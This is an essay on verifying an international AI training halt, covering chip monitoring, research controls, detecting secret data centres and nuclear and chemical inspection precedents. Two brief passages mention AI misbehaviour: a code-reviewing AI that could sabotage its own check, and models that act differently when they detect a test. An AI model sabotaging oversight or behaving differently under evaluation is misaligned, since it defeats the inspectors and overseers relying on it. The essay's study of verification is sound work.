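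The startup Lucid Computing has fitted measuring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, a group that tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes its findings even when they are negative. This is better than letting the builder choose the tests, because a state would attack weaknesses the builder had not thought of.

Amodo described what the two pilots would test but gave no results. A rack typically holds a few dozen chips of this kind, so even after a successful pilot, engineers would still have to show that the method works on thousands of racks with ordinary faults and a host that wants it to fail. The companies also want governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules while others suit only one.

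| Check | What it can establish | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, seals and cameras | Declared chips are present or switched off | Usable now |
| Power meters | Roughly how many chips are working | Usable now, but poor at separating training from inference |
| Limits on network speed | Chips cannot easily train together | Needs minor changes to equipment |
| Taps and recomputation | Sampled work matches the log | Pilot on a single rack |
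| Proofs of inference | An answer came from a particular model | Prototype |
| Secure features in chips | A close record of what each chip did | Unsolved problems, and may need new chips |

Published timetables depend on how much governments and companies invest. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test one kind of secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and monitor it. Harack and colleagues estimate about five years for the whole task of checking what data centres compute. Baker and colleagues list funding, pilots and red teaming among the things all the technical layers need.

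David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert, thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training would, for now, probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David sees the new tools as a way to turn the data centres back on. This view is helpful for thinking about readiness because inspectors can already verify that a known data centre is shut down, so better technology would mainly make a halt less disruptive. Whole-lab inspection, as Choussat and Khoja propose it, might allow inference sooner, but only if the host opened its companies almost completely to inspectors.

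### Research and post-training

Research is harder to check than large training runs, but Lifland gives another reason to check it. If a halt covered only the runs, companies would accumulate better methods without using them, which could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. Other countries might also steal those methods during the halt.

The small experiments Scher describes ran on fewer than eight H100s and used at most about 10²¹ FLOP each. The example data centre could perform that many operations in about ten seconds. An inspector who checked a sample of jobs would almost certainly miss such an experiment, and might not recognise it as important if they did find it.

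Scher lists 28 mechanisms: eight aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at declared chips and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some would only discourage research, not detect it. The table groups the main ones by who could operate them.

| Mechanism | Who could operate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrants | National authorities, perhaps with an international judge | Local officials may warn the suspect |
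| Compulsory staff interviews | National authorities, with foreign inspectors present by agreement | Witnesses can lie or fear their government |
| Monitoring of work computers | Employers under national law, with inspectors overseeing it | Privacy, and work on other devices |
| Signed statements by several employees | Companies and national regulators | Little use against a capable conspiracy |
| Automated code review | Shared between states | Proving that the reviewer sees all the code |
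| Review of training for new methods | Shared between states | Covers only monitored chips |
| Limits on which models chips may run | Shared between states | Chips must prove what they are running |
| Intelligence gathering | Each state separately | Other states may not accept the findings |

Search warrants and interviews depend on national authority because someone needs the legal power to enter locked premises and compel answers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search of their files may reveal work that used few chips. A regulator can use these powers on a company but would struggle to use them on its own government's laboratory.

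Interviews are easier to arrange internationally, and the chemical weapons treaty already gives inspectors the right to question staff at a site. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors but not from their own government. Inspectors should compare what staff say with the dated logs and code, which may be harder to match to a false account than a rehearsed answer.

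Inspectors could use lie detectors to decide whom to interview again, but it would be unfair and unwise to treat the results as proof. Although the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of their staff, Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose 10 of 5,000 researchers are secretly breaking the rules, and a test flags 80 per cent of the guilty and 10 per cent of the innocent. It would flag 507 people, of whom only 8 would be guilty.

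Automated code review would be easier for two states to share. An AI system would read every program and experiment log in a laboratory and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would see few of the company's secrets. Scher identifies two weaknesses in this approach. Inspectors may not know whether the review happens every time, and the reviewing system could be tricked or could itself sabotage the check. States would also have to agree on what the system should look for. A new training method may be easy to describe, but a small change in the data can matter as much and look routine.

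One of Scher's more promising ideas is to look for forbidden research when someone tries to use it. A group that develops a better method on a few hidden chips will eventually want a large cluster. If inspectors review the code for all training on monitored clusters, they can ask where an unfamiliar method came from. This would not catch a group with a large hidden data centre, but it would keep the group from using the largest declared data centres.

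The same approach could apply to post-training. Under a rule that allowed small training jobs, each company would submit its code, data and starting model before a job began. Inspectors would then recompute a few steps to check that the company had followed the plan. Scher notes that methods for proving which data trained a model need more research. Even with a reliable method, inspectors would need to decide which data count as an improvement. One proposal in the catalogue would limit computer code to 5 per cent of the training data, to keep new models from becoming good at AI research.

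Inspectors could also look for signs of forbidden research by testing a company's models regularly. If the models improve while the company reports no change in its compute or methods, the improvement needs an explanation. Testing requires less access to a laboratory, and a national regulator or another state could test any public model. But nobody can yet predict capability accurately from compute and methods, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A surprising score is therefore a reason to investigate, but scores in the expected range are only weak evidence that the company is complying.

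Rules about the purpose of research are harder to check by sampling than rules about inference. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects that the companies say do not improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If mislabelled projects used 10 per cent of that compute, the chance that the sample would include none of them is only 4 per cent. If they used 2 per cent, the chance rises to 55 per cent. These figures also assume that the auditor can recognise a false label, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research.

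Requiring researchers to register their plans in advance would help with honest mistakes. Scher points out that it would also stop anyone who ran an unregistered experiment from later using the excuse that it had seemed permitted. Approval would need to be quick and largely automated, because people who run many experiments a week could not work at the pace of the ethics committees that review research on human subjects.

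All the checks on staff will lose value as AI systems take over research. A secret project now usually needs skilled people as well as chips, and those people can reveal it. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the work, a project will need only the chips. Inspectors could monitor AI agents more closely than human employees, and with fewer legal and moral objections, but only on computers they know about. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban.

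## Finding undeclared training and proving a breach

Inspectors cannot sample the logs of a secret data centre, so someone has to notice it from outside or hear about it from a person who works there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five sources of leads that a state can use without the suspected country's consent. National authorities can use the same sources at home, where they also have the power to search.

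| Lead | What a foreign state can do | What national authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Look for cooling equipment and waste heat | The same, then send police to the door |
| Electricity use | Estimate it from outside or steal grid data | Demand meter readings from the power company |
| Chip sales and customs records | Compare exports to a country with the chips it declares | Demand invoices from every seller |
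| Payments | Watch transactions that pass through its own banks | Require banks to report suspicious purchases |
| Insiders | Recruit them or take them in | Protect and reward them |

Wasil and colleagues find infrared images particularly promising, because AI chips give off heat that is hard to mask. But heat doesn't show what a machine is doing. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected heat from it. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. Without going inside, a foreign government with the same reading could only have guessed at the source of the heat.

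Small sites may not stand out. At the speed assumed earlier, about 130 H100s would take 90 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. They would draw roughly 90 kilowatts, no more than a small factory might use. A run a hundred times larger would need about 13,000 chips and 9 megawatts over the same period, which is much harder to hide. Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to detect very large secret runs, but sales records are more likely to reveal small ones, at least where the chips are imported.

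### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might train one model across thousands of clusters linked over the internet, each too small to need registration under the draft treaty. The draft forbids this, but an inspector who found one cluster would see only a few permitted chips, and the owner could deny that they were part of anything larger. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises a study of this problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft. The study simulated such networks by extrapolating from published experiments. MIRI then added a second limit to the draft, requiring owners also to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in sixteen H100s.

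MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and that the violator would need five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of these tens of thousands of sites. One of them might reveal the operation, or inspectors might find evidence at one site that led them to the rest. Governments would also have located most existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few to hide. MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret.

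That is probably right for a company, but less certain for a government. If 500 technicians each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the network, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 per cent. If fear of the security services cut each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 5 per cent. The technicians might not even know what the machines were for. The initial search for chips also depends on each country's government, and a government that meant to cheat would be searching for its own chips.

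National police can ask internet providers which addresses exchange unusual amounts of data, then search several of them at once, whereas international inspectors would have to ask the host government for both the records and permission to enter the sites. MIRI expects the United States and China to be able to order inspections at random or on suspicion, though the draft's consensus rule might let either country block a visit to its own territory.

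### Protecting people who report their own government

A government can offer large rewards to people who report a company. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, an investment bank. The bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and their awards totalled $83 million.

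Protecting someone from their own state is much harder. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear research centre, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty on AI could forbid governments to punish people who talk to inspectors, but a government that had secretly broken the halt would itself decide whether to obey that rule.

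Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government might also block its employees from contacting an inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution. If inspectors speak privately to all 200 people at a laboratory, the government cannot tell from the meetings alone who informed on it. But if only four of them knew about the secret run, the government will suspect those four as soon as inspectors ask about the run. Inspectors could wait and find another reason for a visit, but the run would continue in the meantime. They are also unlikely to meet the staff of an undeclared site.

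A whistleblower against a government is safest if they leave the country, preferably with their family, before the information comes out. The states most willing to arrange this are usually rivals of the suspected state, so the whistleblower often becomes a source for a foreign intelligence service.

### Relying on other states' intelligence

International agencies have no spies of their own. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear sites using its own limited information and tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share. The IAEA's older safeguards repeatedly missed such sites, including Iraq's.

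This dependence lets a few governments influence where an agency looks. They can pass on tips about their enemies, keep quiet about their friends and choose when to share what they know. Under a training halt, the governments with the best intelligence would include the United States and China, which are also the two that most need monitoring.

Sharing intelligence is also risky for the government that supplies it. A satellite picture reveals how much the satellite can see, and a report from inside a laboratory may identify the person who wrote it. Governments therefore tell an agency less than they know, and the agency may be unable to show its other members why it suspects a site. Commercial satellites can now pick out objects less than a metre across, which reduces the problem for buildings but not for what happens inside them.

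### The North Korean dispute of 1992 and 1993

The IAEA's dispute with North Korea shows how an agency can use a state's intelligence without basing its whole case on it. Samples of North Korea's plutonium, and of the waste left by separating it, contradicted the country's first declaration. Inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, about two months after the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

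North Korea had allowed the sampling without realising how much it could reveal. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American government laboratory, a former inspector recalls that the agency's work in Iraq had greatly improved its technical abilities. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match". North Korea had not declared the plutonium that should have matched the waste, or the waste that should have matched the plutonium. The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

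Satellite pictures helped inspectors decide where to look. In September 1992 IAEA officials briefly visited two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. They were convinced that one was unrelated to nuclear work and dropped it. At the other they saw what appeared to be a one-storey military building. Pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping, whose layout suggested waste storage. Other pictures showed a second apparent waste site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. The United States had supplied the images, according to Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from the agency's official history.

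North Korea refused to let inspectors sample the two suspected waste sites, saying that both were military and objecting that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore the pictures. This was a good answer, because a government that distrusted American intelligence could still consider the laboratory results. North Korea was not satisfied, and Pak (1994), in *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, accused the agency of inventing the inconsistencies from "false intelligence information" and of joining a hostile American policy. By the agency's account, it had found the inconsistencies first and had become interested in the pictures because of them.

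On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, the agency's procedure for going beyond the places it routinely visits. The agency had never used the procedure for an undeclared site. Its board met in closed session to see the pictures, supported the request and asked for a report within a month. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found the country in breach. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply on 11 May, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. Blix's request had come about seven months after the first inconsistencies, and the resolution came 91 days after the request.

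The inspectors still could not enter the two sites when North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor in May 1994, putting other evidence at risk. Blix warned that the chance to set aside rods for later measurement would be "lost within days", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Fischer writes that North Korea unloaded the fuel in a way that made the reactor's history virtually impossible to reconstruct, though Pak insisted that its records preserved the order of the rods. Roughly a decade after the first declaration, the IAEA still could not verify that the declaration was correct and complete.

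An agency checking a training halt would need an equivalent of those samples, such as a gap in a country's chip account or an unexplained improvement in a public model. It would also have to secure the evidence sooner, since operators can delete a job log in seconds.

### Challenge inspections

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to prevent states from stalling as North Korea did. Under the treaty's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state accused by another member has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

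The treaty's annex, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets a deadline for each step.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The accused state receives the request | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| The host takes them to the edge of the site | 36 hours after their arrival |
| The host gives them access inside | 108 hours after their arrival |
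| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to their office |
| The accused state sees a draft final report | 20 days after the inspection ends |

If the notice is the minimum and each later step takes the maximum time, the preliminary report arrives about eleven and a half days after the notice, plus the inspectors' journey home. While they wait to enter, the inspectors may search departing goods vehicles. That makes sense for drums of chemicals but would do little at a data centre, where operators could erase the logs or continue the run. In 108 hours, 100,000 H100s could reach 39 times the draft treaty's compute limit. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors access within hours, or require the host to disconnect the site and preserve its records as soon as it receives the notice.

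No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Trapp, who advised on the treaty's negotiation and later worked for the OPCW, writes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that states seem to have feared "excessive political risks". A failed inspection could also have damaged the procedure. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can advertise its innocence, and the council may consider making the accuser pay if the request was abusive.

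Syria gave states plenty of reason to request a challenge inspection, but they relied instead on special missions to which the Syrian government agreed. In 2013 the Executive Council told inspectors to visit any further site that a member linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the director-general thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. Trapp reports that nobody used that power either. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines the legal route they could have taken instead.

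The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW (2026) reported in April that more than 100 places may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, and that inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025. For more than a decade, any OPCW member could have asked for an inspection of any of these places.

There are also practical gaps, which are easy to fix in advance. By May 2025, for example, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not told it where inspectors should enter their country. The political problem might shrink if each side had a yearly quota of short-notice visits, as under New START, because sending inspectors would no longer amount to an accusation.

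### How quickly a verifier has to act

To stop a banned run, a verifier has to find it and governments have to respond before it ends. If D is the delay before detection, R the time needed to confirm the breach and respond, and T the length of the run, the condition is

D + R < T

If an undeclared training run takes 90 days and governments need 20 days to confirm the breach and respond, they must detect it within 70 days to stop it before it finishes. If inspectors visit every 90 days, a violator can start just after they leave, so detection and response can take up to 110 days and the run can finish first. If they visit every 30 days, detection and response take at most 50 days, when the run still has at least 40 days left.

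Under quarterly visits, a violator who started on a random day would still have a 78 per cent chance of being stopped, but one who knows the timetable will not pick a random day. Unpredictable visits are therefore better than the same number on fixed dates. The calculation also assumes that a visit always exposes the run. If each monthly visit had only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, a violator who started just after one would face two more before day 70, giving inspectors a 75 per cent chance of catching the run in time. For a site that inspectors do not know about, D depends on when a lead arrives, not on how often they visit other sites.

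With three times as many chips, the same run might take 30 days, and inspectors would have only 10 days to find it. In the worst case, monthly visits would then not catch it in time.

The IAEA's timeliness goals for detecting the loss of enough nuclear material for a bomb are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components, and they cover only detection. An agency that copied this approach for the 90-day run would aim to detect it within 90 days, just as it finished, so the goal should be less than 70 days.

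Twenty days may be optimistic for an international response. A challenge inspection could take more than half of that time before anyone decided what to do. In North Korea's case, 91 days passed between a formal request and a resolution that only called on it to comply. At that pace, a 90-day training run would finish before the resolution passed, even if it were detected the day it began.

A national regulator can act much faster. In an urgent case, an American judge can issue a temporary order the same day without hearing from the company first. But a regulator that relied on quarterly visits might not find an undeclared training run until it had ended.

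### After a breach is proved

The two systems differ most after the evidence has been collected. A national court can stop a company and punish the people responsible, and the company has no vote on the judgment. Inspectors from an international agency report facts to its member states, which decide whether those facts show a breach.

Trapp explains that the chemical weapons treaty's negotiators saw a finding of breach as a political decision, with the Executive Council having the central role. The council can ask a state to correct the problem, and the full membership can limit that state's rights or recommend joint action against it. Either body can take grave cases to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

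This process nearly stopped over Syria. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW attributed several chemical attacks to Syrian forces, and Russia vetoed attempts to extend the team's mandate. The Executive Council then considered a draft from Iran and Russia that questioned the investigation and one from the United States and three other countries that blamed the Syrian government, but it could not agree on a position. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible, and some of the countries that voted against argued that this amounted to changing the treaty. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, nearly eight years after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

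If the United States or China were proven to have breached a training halt, it could veto any Security Council sanctions against it. Other governments could restrict trade, attack the data centre or resume their own training. The threat to resume training is believable, but carrying it out would lead to several banned runs instead of one. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement mostly open, but suggest that small-scale chip smuggling should bring a weaker response than an illegal training run. Governments would have to agree on a scale of responses before the halt began, because 20 days is too short to negotiate one.

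National courts can sometimes act on evidence gathered by international bodies. The OPCW can pass its findings on Syria to a UN body that shares evidence with national prosecutors. If a company broke a training halt without its government's knowledge, foreign inspectors could give their evidence to the local police, who could stop the run within days. This would not work if the government had ordered the run.

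### Correcting false alarms

Some suspicions will be wrong, as the West Midlands police discovered. In a national system, a judge usually reviews the evidence before a search. The company can then produce its logs, challenge the regulator's experts and appeal, but it may not recover its losses. American courts normally require a party seeking a temporary order to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrongful, but the federal government is exempt.

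Between states, a visit is often the best way to correct a mistaken suspicion. The IAEA dropped its suspicion of one of two sites at Yongbyon after its officials had seen it. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. An American team went there in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. Correcting that suspicion took about nine months and required North Korea's consent.

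The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a member ask another state for an explanation before requesting an inspection, and the other state has ten days to answer. After an inspection, the Executive Council reviews whether the accuser abused the procedure. Ten days would be half of the time allowed for confirmation and response in the 90-day example. To keep a banned run from advancing during that time, the accused state could switch off the suspected chips, under a seal or a camera, until it answers. An honest state would lose only a few days' use of the chips, and the accuser could pay for that loss if the suspicion proved false.

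This works only if the accuser is willing to wait for the answer. When a government acts on its own intelligence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, no court or agency can reverse the decision in time.

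## Dividing the work between national regulators and international inspectors

In nuclear and chemical inspections, a national authority collects figures from companies, and foreign inspectors test some of them. The authority has the legal power to demand the figures, and the inspectors have less reason to protect the government that supplied them. An international training halt would probably have to work similarly, because no agency could hire enough people to read every job log.

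### Nuclear accounts and independent checks

The IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons dates from the early 1970s. Each state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the agency must verify that system's findings, partly by making its own measurements. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The plant operator records what arrives and leaves, and takes stock of everything about once a year.
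2. The national authority collects the operator's figures and reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month.
3. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the plant's books and measure a sample of the material.
4. The agency draws its own conclusion, whatever the national authority has found.

Inspectors pay close attention to the material that nobody can account for:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

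The recorded and measured stocks of uranium powder rarely match exactly, because some powder sticks in pipes and no scale is perfect. Chips can be counted one by one, so a data centre's records should match its count. Suppose it starts the quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000, removes 2,000 and counts 102,700 at the end. The 300 missing chips, if each is about as fast as an H100, could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 39 days. The national regulator would normally notice the gap first. If it didn't report the gap, foreign inspectors could find it only with their own count and the supplier's delivery records.

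A state that keeps good accounts can also face fewer inspections. When the IAEA decides how often to inspect, it must consider how effective the national accounting system is, including whether it is independent of the plant operators. An AI agency could likewise send fewer inspectors to a country whose regulator extracts job logs itself instead of accepting companies' summaries. But it should not reduce its visits much where it suspects the government of a breach, because even a skilled regulator may issue a clean report when its own government is at fault.

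### Sharing the work with Euratom

Some regions have a third layer between the national authority and the IAEA. In Euratom, the European nuclear community, European Commission inspectors can enter civil nuclear sites in every member state. Unlike the IAEA, the Commission can also punish a company directly. In 1990 it placed a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after the company accidentally shipped uranium to the United States.

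An agreement that took effect in 1977 brought the IAEA into the plants that Euratom inspected. IAEA inspectors were supposed to do part of their work by watching Euratom's inspectors, so two teams did one job and the IAEA still relied on Euratom's measurements. In 1992 the two agencies adopted the principle of "one job, one person". They shared equipment and laboratory work, and if a task needed only one inspector, only one agency sent someone. Each still drew its own conclusions. The change substantially reduced the time that IAEA inspectors spent in the European Union and freed them to work in other countries.

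If a trusted regional or national body filled one of the two posts at each of the 100 AI data centres in the earlier staffing example, the international agency would need about 500 staff instead of 1,000. This reduction would not be worthwhile if the second inspector worked for the government under suspicion, because the international inspector would then have nobody independent to confirm what they saw.

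### Argentina, Brazil and ABACC

Argentina and Brazil both had secret uranium enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in 1987. In 1991 the two countries set up a common system of accounting for nuclear material and a joint agency, ABACC, to check it. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The IAEA joined through a four-way agreement that came into force in 1994, and ABACC and the IAEA must each reach their own conclusions.

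ABACC is cheap to run. It has around 20 permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and a budget of a few million dollars a year, and it draws on about 100 inspectors who otherwise work for the Brazilian and Argentine governments and their nuclear bodies. By comparison, the IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards worldwide. ABACC's inspectors already understand the technology, and each country has its own reasons to look closely at its neighbour.

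The arrangement between Brazil and Argentina has not ended disputes over secrecy. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The IAEA wanted a better view, and the two sides took months to agree on how much inspectors could see. Brazil and Argentina have also declined to adopt the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access. A regional agency can make it easier for a government to accept further inspection, but it can also give the government an argument for refusing it.

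ABACC is the closest precedent for an American–Chinese inspectorate, but Argentina and Brazil had an easier task. Both had recently returned to civilian rule, neither had a nuclear weapon, and they were already improving their relations. The United States and China would start with less goodwill, and each would have more it wanted to keep secret from the other.

### National authorities under the chemical weapons treaty

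Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other members, and must make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law. National officials collect declarations from chemical companies, send them to the OPCW, and accompany its inspectors to the factories. The inspectors therefore do not have to negotiate with each company, and each company deals with officials who know its business and its legal rights.

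The OPCW has about 500 staff and an annual budget of roughly €80 million. Before the pandemic it carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, while its members had declared about 5,000 factories open to inspection, so in a typical year around 95 per cent of these factories had no international inspection. The OPCW visits the more dangerous sites more often, but at most factories only the national authority makes regular checks.

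International inspections can stall if a country has no working national authority. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the American implementing law until October 1998, and American companies did not submit their industrial declarations until 2000. Other members complained that inspectors were visiting their factories but not American ones. Decades later, dozens of members still lacked laws covering everything the treaty requires. Under a training halt, legislatures would need to decide who collects chip declarations in less than three years.

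### How the AI proposals divide the tasks

The main AI proposals all give national authorities a large part of the work, but they disagree about who should check the results. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes each state locate its own chip clusters and move them into declared sites while foreign inspectors watch. An owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner could not explain the missing 300 chips by claiming they had been scrapped.

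The draft's Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks, with divisions for areas including chip tracking, chip use and research controls. It would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would also run their own verification. This resembles ABACC and the IAEA working side by side, except that the two rivals would oversee the agency, appointing its head, approving its budget and initially paying for it. That might satisfy Washington and Beijing, but only they would be promised full information, so a third country would have to trust what they chose to share.

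Scher and colleagues also try to make the procedures in their draft faster than those of the chemical treaty. A state accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself instead of ten, and would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection. The draft caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country. A large data centre could still exceed the training limit within those 24 hours.

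Belfield relies more on national regulators, with an International AI Agency monitoring whether their systems meet a common standard. The agency would develop in stages, from testing models to trial inspections of data centres. States without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. This incentive should work on countries that buy their chips from abroad, but it would have the least influence over the two states that matter most. It's weak against the United States, which controls the supply, and it will weaken against China as China makes more of its own chips.

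The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and work with other countries to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan relies mainly on companies making all AI research public, so that other nations can see what they are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders. The plan also accepts "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal failed.

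The Institute for Progress (IFP) made recommendations in 2026 to prepare the American government for an inspectorate, though it does not propose creating one yet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would grow to at least 184 staff and $84 million a year, which is close to the budget of the entire OPCW, and could place staff inside AI companies. A consortium of government, industry and philanthropists would build test hardware and hold a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for catching other teams cheating. Intelligence agencies would learn to find foreign chips without the host country's help.

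IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits at home today, without new technology, but a reliable international deal would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. This division seems broadly right, though a legal threat works only if a law permits the order to halt training.

### Whether AI 2040 could happen

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan treats a shared danger as if it were a deal that both governments would want to keep. Monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or its relative power change. The terms that might attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*,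 likewise expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

Friedman also doubts the timetable. The plan calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, and allows about three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement. By the project's own assessment, much of the core verification work had not started or was behind schedule. Even a "trustless" system would require each side to trust the first chip declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes.

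According to Friedman, those who wrote the plan individually put the chance of it happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combining these estimates suggests a 2 to 8 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and it survives a decade without serious impairment.

The AI Futures Project anticipates part of this criticism. It presents the plan as a recommendation, "not a prediction", and asks critics to compare it with the best rival plans instead of an imaginary one without hard choices. In the post announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "plausible enough to aim for". This is a fair answer to the complaint that the plan is unlikely, since an unlikely plan can still be the best one available. But it doesn't address the complaint about bargaining, because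 better monitoring would not produce a deal if no division of the gains would satisfy both governments.

Friedman does support smaller steps, including notifications, limited access to civilian data centres and obligations that either side can reverse. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to their much stricter treaty, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Their end goals differ greatly, but a government could take the same first steps under either proposal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the treaty methods of the superpower era are unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes, which is another reason to start small.

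### Who could do each task

The table shows who does each of the seven tasks of verifying a halt in three cases. Cells marked "E" are based mainly on the record of a working legal or inspection system, and cells marked "J" are based mainly on judgement. Nobody has yet verified a worldwide training halt, so the evidence for the E cells comes from other fields.

| Task | One company | Two rival states | All states with large compute |
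|---|---|---|---|
| Define the ban | Legislature and regulator, because only they can bind the company (E) | A joint commission, because neither state will accept the other's wording (E) | An agency proposes and members approve, because constant renegotiation would be too slow (J) |
| Obtain declarations | Regulator, because it can punish false returns (E) | Each state declares to the other, because each knows its own sites (E) | National authorities collect and the agency compiles, because companies answer to national law (E) |
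| Confirm known sites have stopped | Regulator, with embedded evaluators, because they can compare logs with machines (J) | The rival's inspectors, because the host may be the violator (E) | Agency inspectors, sharing routine work with national staff to save money (E) |
| Check research and small training | Regulator, because it can compel staff to answer (J) | Host regulator, with foreign spot checks, because full access exposes methods (J) | Mostly national regulators, because the agency would lack experts (J) |
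| Search for undeclared work | Regulator and police, because they can get warrants and suppliers' records (E) | Each state's intelligence services, because the host may hide its own sites (E) | Members supply leads and the agency inspects, because it has no spies (E) |
| Establish a breach | A court, because it can hear both sides (E) | Each state decides, because no court stands above them (E) | The agency reports facts and members judge them, because they must act on the result (E) |
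| Penalise or certify a restart | Courts penalise and the regulator certifies, because both have legal authority (J) | Each state can retaliate, but both should approve a restart to avoid a surprise race (J) | Members penalise and the agency certifies, so that everyone restarts under one standard (J) |

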